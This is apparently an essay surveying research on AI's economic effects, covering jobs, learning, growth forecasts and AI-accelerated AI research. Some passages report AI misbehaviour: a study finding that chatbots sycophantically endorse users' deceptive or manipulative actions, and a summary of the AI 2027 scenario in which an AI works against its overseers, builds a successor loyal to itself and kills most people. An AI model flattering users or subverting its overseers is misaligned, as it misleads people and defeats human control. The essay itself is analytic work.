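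Unemployment figures look less alarming. Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 paper by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who takes a shop job after failing to find work as a programmer is still employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds down by about 2%. Tyler Atkinson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculates that even if the whole decline had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the US rate by 0.1 percentage points.

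Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra staff and randomly assigned each manager a type of work. When the work required judgment and knowledge of the context, managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. That suggests juniors are at risk because their tasks are simple, not because they are young. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase for experienced workers. These are stated intentions, which firms may not carry out.

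### Learning, companionship and advice

Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of the messages consumers sent to ChatGPT in mid-2025 were unrelated to paid work.

The design of an AI tool can determine whether it helps or harms pupils' learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm, but it didn't improve exam results. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and a school that looked only at their practice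 scores would have missed it too.

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared lessons from a carefully built AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. However, the tests came straight after the lessons, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone.

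Few people planned for AI to be used for companionship. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person. But in a four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users by Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but let people choose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

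Chatbots tend to side with the person asking for advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, such advice made participants more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated it as better advice and trusted it more. Training models on users' ratings would therefore tend to make them side with users even more.

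All these studies are short, and none measures what years of use do to a child's education or an adult's friendships.

### How fast the changes are coming

People who expect rapid change can point to the early stages of work. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's effect on commits grew from 40% with autocomplete to 180% with today's agents in about four years, and the software company reached its target in ten months. At the end of the process, releases are up by 30%, people use new apps no more than before, and there is no visible loss in total employment, which proponents of the normal technology account can cite in support of their view.

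The comparison between autocomplete and the full set of tools favours the slow account. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10% in the more exact estimates. The full set of tools raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Releases have grown with each advance, but the fraction of the extra activity that reaches them has not, so better tools haven't yet loosened the human bottleneck in the public projects this research covers. Automating reviews, as one company did, could loosen it.

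Employment figures are even less conclusive. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found no link between exposure to AI and American jobs gained or lost up to early 2026, in either existing or new workplaces. In their model of the economy, AI immediately cuts the work needed for existing products, while new products and firms take time to grow. A sudden gain in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years, which is closer to how firms have adopted AI so far, causes a dip of only a quarter of a percent, which would be very hard to see in national statistics. They acknowledge that their model predicts the lack of a link, but that they would also find none if AI had no effect on jobs at all.

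Payroll statistics also record losses sooner than gains. When a firm needs fewer support staff, the figures soon reflect it, but someone who uses AI to start a business may work alone for years before hiring anyone. In the computing era, firms that hired their first employees in 1978 or later took until 1998 to reach 42% of American payroll jobs. Recent studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10% to 20% more new businesses forming in the industries where AI can do much of a founder's work. It is too early to know whether most of those businesses will employ anyone.

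## From automated tasks to economic growth

In programming, much of the extra activity that AI produces never reaches a finished release. Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth have to estimate a similar loss across the whole economy, between the tasks that machines can do and total output. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. By contrast, some growth models produce explosive growth of 30% a year or more.

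### Acemoglu's estimate

To get from tasks to productivity, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in the study of productivity:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy spends $100 on all its tasks, and AI makes $5 worth of them a fifth cheaper. The same output now costs $99. The economy can use the spare $1 of labour and capital elsewhere, which raises output by about 1%.

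Acemoglu uses earlier research on what language models could speed up to estimate that about 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, are exposed to AI. He assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of these within ten years, a share he takes from research that compared the cost of computer-vision systems with the wages they would save. The share of tasks affected is therefore 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6%.

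He estimates the cost saving by averaging two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, and gets a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%. The productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu's April 2024 draft had put the gain at 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned that this is the total for the decade, not an annual figure, and comes to only about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even 0.71% might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks with a clear measure of success, and he expects AI to learn more slowly where good decisions depend on context and nobody can score the outcome. Allowing for such tasks brought the draft's figure below 0.55%.

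The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Acemoglu's values.

| Input changed | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 54% instead of 27% | 1.3% |
| 50% of tasks exposed instead of 19.9% | 1.7% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating instead of 23% | 2.9% |

The 23% figure has the most room to rise and is the most likely to become outdated. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, firms will find more tasks worth automating. But firms also have to pay to adapt a system to their work and check its output, and cheaper computing does little to reduce those costs.

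Making all three changes at once gives a gain of about 14% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. That would be a large boost for a rich country, but it is far below explosive growth, which this formula can't produce with any inputs. Both of its terms are fractions, so their product can't exceed 1. A product of 1 would mean that productivity doubled in ten years, growing about 7% a year. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it would be unreliable long before that point.

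### Replies to Acemoglu

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. Over a decade that adds up to about 7%, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure, though neither estimate relies on exotic assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's formula would give the 7% gain if AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 14.4%.

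*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but omits the most important channels, above all the use of AI in research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more sciences could make discoveries by spending money on computing. This is a fair criticism of the estimate's scope, though the doubling is conjecture.

The low forecasts also rely on dated evidence. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that these forecasts consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4. The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% tested chatbots that helped people with short tasks, whereas the best systems at the end of 2026 can finish some tasks that take a person a week.

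But better AI systems haven't yet produced a visible jump in economic growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, think a massive transformation may come soon, but they call AI's economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to the same delays in adoption and reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Acemoglu's forecast runs to about 2034, so it is too early to judge it.

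### How easily machines can replace people

When AI's effects are large, its contribution to growth depends on how well machine work can stand in for human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers increase their use of machine work relative to human work when the relative price of machine work falls by 1%. When the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements, like ovens and cooks in a kitchen. A single cook doesn't serve many more meals with a hundred ovens than with two. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and a large supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

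Let A be the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, with equal weight and both starting at 1. If σ is the elasticity, output is

Y = (½Aʳ + ½Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If A rises to 100 while H stays at 1, the result depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1), output is 1/(½ × 0.01 + ½) ≈ 1.98, so a hundred times as much machine work less than doubles output. With an elasticity of 2 (r = ½), output is (½ × 10 + ½)² = 30.25.

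| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the machine work | Output with unlimited machine work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30.25 | No limit |

When the elasticity is low, nearly all the benefit comes from the first increases in machine work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first doubling of machine work raises output by a third, but going from a hundred times the original amount to a million times adds only about 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an even lower elasticity, 0.25, for successive steps of software work.

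### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else when they are scarce. The idea goes back to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, partly inspired by the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which a failed rubber seal destroyed a space shuttle whose other parts had worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that today's desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than those of the 1970s, but their users aren't 100 million times more productive. Although a computer can solve equations almost instantly, its user still has to decide which ones are worth solving.

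With Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, Jones has worked out how much an economy would gain if some of its tasks became infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by only about 2%. If it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1%.

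They then suppose that AI automates half of all labour, or about a third of GDP, again with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by about 19% (their March 2026 draft prints 18%). That is far more than Acemoglu forecasts, but it is a one-off gain that would take years to achieve. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to argue that AI can advance very quickly while the economy changes modestly.

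The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The same automation raises GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples it at 0.75. The result also depends on how many tasks remain. If machines took over 95% of the economy, output would rise 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 20-fold at 0.5.

Weak links limit an economy's gains from AI, but they don't limit the harm in the same way. Jones warns that growth requires people to strengthen nearly every link in the chain, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. AI that is superhuman at programming could do great damage to the financial system even if it did little for GDP.

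### How growth could become explosive

Tom Davidson set out the case for explosive growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again, so growth sped up over the centuries. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, because extra wealth no longer led to more people. AI that could do people's work would restore the loop, because an economy can turn its output into machines much faster than it can raise and educate people.

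Full automation isn't enough by itself, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is Y = B × K, where K is the stock of machines and other capital and B is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. While B stays constant, the economy grows at

(share of output invested × B) − share of capital that wears out each year.

Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with 20% of output invested, 5% of capital wearing out each year and a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, so B, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.4. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, no faster than today's. To reach 30%, B would have to be 1.75, more than four times as high. Doubling the share of output invested would halve the B required, but people would have to consume less in the meantime.

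Growth becomes explosive when B itself keeps rising. If machines also do the research that improves machines, a richer economy can afford more research, which makes its capital more productive and the economy richer still. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) accordingly modelled automation in two places, the production of goods and the production of ideas. They found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated both, but that bottlenecks could prevent it. Trammell and Korinek, in a survey they revised in 2026, derive the conditions under which extensive automation changes the pattern of growth, as Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reports. (The special case in which AI does AI research is a separate question.)

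Growiec and colleagues build the shift into their production function. Output requires both physical capital and cognitive work, and neither can replace the other. Humans and AI both supply the cognitive work. While AI is a tool, the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so human thought remains essential. Once AI can do every essential task, the elasticity rises above 1, and the economy can expand without more human work. In the period between, people remain essential for some tasks but not for others.

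Economic growth would still have a bottleneck if machine thought became abundant. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, that bottleneck becomes physical capital, especially computing hardware and robots, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as capital. An economy therefore couldn't keep growing by 30% a year unless its stock of data centres, robots and other equipment also grew by 30% a year.

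### A simulation with both forces

Jones and Tonetti combine the feedback from research and the drag from weak links in one model. Machines can fully replace people at a task once they are cheap enough, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so a shortage of any task holds back the rest. To set the speed of automation in the model, they studied American industry since 1950 and estimated that machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

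They then simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of the private sector as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy can reach infinite income, but in the model this is the point at which nothing restrains growth any longer. The fast case starts at 4.2% growth in 2020, about double the actual rate, so it works better as an illustration than as a forecast.

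The difference depends on Φ, a number that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to income raised to the power Φ − 1, so growth speeds up as people get richer if Φ is above 1. In the computer case Φ is 2.06, and the simplified model gives an explosion after 1/(1.06 × 0.042) years, or a little over 22. In the full simulation, the explosion takes nearly 40 years because the economy first has to automate its last weak links.

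In the private-sector case Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold. Growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1%, this is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. The eventual rate would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 32% if it were 0.97. Because small errors in the inputs would greatly change the long-run forecast, the model supports a slow start much more strongly than a permanent limit on growth.

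Some of those inputs are shaky. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in different years, a method they call heroic. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, their estimate of machines' minimum lead over people in the private sector fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

History offers some independent support for their caution. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and none of electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics or the internet permanently raised that rate. But each left people with essential work to do, so the record can't show what happens when machines do all of it. Jones himself considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

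*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's response to a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, higher than in the March draft. Bayesian Investor agrees with Jones that AI may become very powerful, but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than double Jones's figure. This is mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

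### Land, energy and machines

AI can't create land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist notes. If physical goods remain essential, automating mental work will not make up for a shortage of copper or electricity. Factories, mines and power stations also take years to build.

People who expect explosive growth reply that such limits are far away. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts from the Sun. Even if energy use grew in step with output, ten years of 30% growth would require less than 0.2% of that sunlight. But at 30% a year, energy use would match all the sunlight reaching the planet after about 35 years, compared with some 300 years at 3%. Physical limits could therefore allow one burst of explosive growth before ending it.

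The speed of construction is a more immediate obstacle. Robots could in principle work around the clock and build more robots, but no one has shown that an entire supply chain, from the mine to the finished machine, can double every two or three years. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and considered most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left physical bottlenecks as an open question.

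O'Neill and colleagues object that explosive growth, even if possible, could be catastrophic for the environment. It has been hard to grow economies without increasing environmental damage, and when a factory becomes more efficient, people tend to produce and consume more. AI might find cleaner methods of production, but a decade of 30% annual growth would make the economy about fourteen times larger, so these methods would have to cut the damage per unit of output by about 93% just to keep total damage from rising.

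### Regulation

Governments can keep a weak link in place by law. If a doctor must approve every treatment or an official must sign every building permit, the time people have for this work limits output, however capable the machines are. Governments may also have good reasons to go slowly. Ruan cites a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Lensman, which shows that gradual adoption of a transformative technology can be best for society when its harms are uncertain and the firms adopting it don't bear all of the harm themselves.

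The usual reply is that competition would push countries to relax such rules. A country growing by 30% a year would overtake one ten times its size growing by 3% in about ten years. Most governments would probably reconsider their own rules if they saw a rival catching up that quickly, particularly if its growth also paid for a larger army. But the argument holds only if at least one country permits nearly full automation and can obtain the chips, energy and materials for it. Governments that feared the consequences could also agree with one another to limit automation. Erdil and Besiroglu count the strength of the regulatory response among the main uncertainties.

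### Demand

One version of this objection is that people will run out of things to buy. O'Neill and colleagues list saturated demand among the assumptions behind low forecasts. Another version is that workers who lose their wages can't buy what the machines make. The reply to both is that somebody receives the income from every sale. Owners of capital may spend it on new machines, research or spacecraft, and governments can tax and redistribute it. Output could therefore grow very quickly without ordinary consumers buying fourteen times as much, although many people might see little of the gain.

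As machine-made goods become cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things that still need human work, which would slow economic growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Suppose half of all spending goes to industries growing by 30% a year and half to industries growing by 1%. The economy then grows by about 15.5%. If the fast-growing industries' share of spending falls to a tenth, the economy's growth drops to 3.9%, even though the machines are improving as quickly as before.

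This drag disappears if machines can also do the slow work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may stay with people for decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could do the wiring, but sports spectators may want to watch people however good robots become. If people keep spending heavily on work that they want humans to do, growth could slow even after machines can do everything.

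### The assumptions behind the forecasts

Acemoglu's figure requires AI to affect only about a twentieth of the economy's tasks within the decade, with moderate savings on each and no large boost to research. Growth stays slow for longer, as in Jones and Tonetti's main case, only if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and people remain necessary for a shrinking but essential set of them. Explosive growth requires machines to take over almost all essential work, including physical tasks and research. The stock of machines must also be able to expand quickly, and governments must allow it to.

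Estimates of the elasticity can't resolve the disagreement. Jones and Tonetti cite Young (2025), which puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.4 to 0.5. This seems to favour the weak-link view, but the estimate comes from an economy in which machines could do only some tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can be explosive once machines can do every task, even if substitution across tasks is low. The disagreement is then about how long the last human tasks will remain, and past data provide little evidence about that.

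Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it mostly to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists leave out of their forecasts. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, suggests that this second explanation is incomplete. Experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Faster AI progress alone would therefore not make their growth forecasts agree.

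## Whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress

In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth takes off because machines improve the research that improves machines. This loop could happen first in AI research, where it is called recursive self-improvement, because much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

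*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may run short of something AI can't supply. The paper avoids the term "recursive self-improvement" in its own model because people mean different things by it. A July note from METR (2026), with two of the same authors, explains that some people apply the term to any use of AI in AI research and others only to AI that improves itself without human help. The paper instead asks whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more staff or computing power.

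### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Let r be the number of times S doubles for each doubling of research effort.

If AI does all the research, doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. In the simplest version of the model, software then grows at a rate proportional to S^(r − 1), and each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. That is about 13% less time at r = 1.2 and about 15% more at r = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

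| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months |

The percentages depend on the version of the model. If doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of discovery, and ideas get harder to find, the figures are 11% less and 19% more. The dividing line is r = 1 in both versions.

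At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which no real process could achieve. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows when those frictions would start to matter for AI research.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1, the dividing line between progress that slows down and progress that speeds up. They don't claim much precision, and the estimates of software progress they list go as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 if effort still tripled. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used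 a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes.

An r above 1 also wouldn't show that today's progress sustains itself, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues handle the present case with a condition that amounts to

r × e × 6.5 > 1,

where e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from past models, in which doubling the effective computing behind a model added about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). With r at 1, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

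They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives about 0.09. The left side of the condition is then about 0.56, a little over half the required value, so r would have to be about 1.8 to meet the condition.

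The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, which would put the loop further from sustaining itself. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and each new model in that time seems to have helped more than the one before, so the current value could be higher. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

### Ideas need experiments

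The main objection to the simple model is that research requires chips as well as thinking, because AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used nearly all the rest.

Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on people and two thirds on computing power for experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research effort responds to it. Doubling the amount of thinking without adding computing power would then raise research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%. For the loop to sustain itself, r would have to exceed 3.

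That is a pessimistic case, because better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, even a brilliant AI researcher with a fixed stock of chips would soon have little useful work to do. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing, but their results were inconclusive.

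The world's AI computing capacity is also growing, by about 3.3 times a year, and revenue from better AI pays for more of it. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, slower than the first because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

AI might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing. If AI eliminates almost all the computing needed for one stage but can't improve the other, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. This pattern seems most likely where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard.

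The AI researcher Nathan Lambert shares these doubts in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects. He accepts that AI is already central to building AI, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. An agent can improve one number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He argues that most researchers could find work for three or four agents, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Thousands of copies of a model also tend to have the same ideas, and people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

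Some of these limits would weaken as AI improved, since a better agent could think of tasks for other agents, but Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. He offers his own experience and an analogy with parallel computing as evidence, but no measurements.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives the most detailed account of how this feedback loop could work. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* gives each stage a multiplier for how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

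| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 does much of the engineering | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best humans | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than humans at AI research itself | About 50 times |

The story includes bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs about 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, but its progress is only four times as fast because the company still lacks good research judgment and enough computing power for experiments. Progress becomes fifty times as fast when AI acquires that judgment too.

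By then China has stolen Agent-2, and OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. The story splits when an oversight committee of company leaders and officials must decide how to respond. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which gains control of the economy and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and has new models built with reasoning that people can read. These models become superintelligent in 2028 and remain under the control of a very small group.

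"AI 2027" presented its date as uncertain. Kokotajlo's median estimate at publication was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected the decisive steps later. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on a standard software test by the middle of 2025, when the best real score was about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's superhuman programmer would arrive about a year late, around March 2028.

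At the end of 2025, their new model forecast full automation of coding several years later than their earlier one had. In April 2026, they moved their dates earlier again after faster progress on long software tasks. Changes of that size within months show how much the dates depend on a few trends.

### What the companies report

AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about whether the feedback loop has begun. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

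Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none of the areas measured had reached AL5. These are Anthropic's own figures, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky. The index measures who does the work, which may change a great deal without the work getting much faster.

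OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028. A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the median researcher at the company used almost no agent computing in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. Here too, the evidence comes from the company itself, and spending measures how much researchers value the agents rather than how much the agents discover.

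### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on speed. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

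Anthropic's previous estimates of the speed-up were lower, at 1.5 times or more in September and later about 1.7 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

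Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, a simple reading of the 80% estimate is that Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The base period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the rise. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that a computer can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so progress on messier work may have been slower.

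Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the public report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis. METR's judgment is independent, but it relies on data from Anthropic, the company it was reviewing.

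### From a faster researcher to a faster company

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR found for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys in May, partly because the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

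Even if the twelvefold figure were right, it would be compatible with a doubling. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, speeding up a share p of the work by a factor s makes the whole job

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half alone, the whole would go about 1.85 times as fast. Making that half infinitely fast would only raise the figure to 2. Code review by humans had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder.

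Tests outside the AI companies suggest that AI agents are better at the engineering in AI research than at the rest of the work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least possible time, contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and that they made only small contributions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This test covered only two papers and used models that developers have since surpassed. Still, its results fit what Anthropic's staff told METR, that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people.

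However, Claude's research judgment has improved in Anthropic's own test, which compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

### Whether the pace will keep rising

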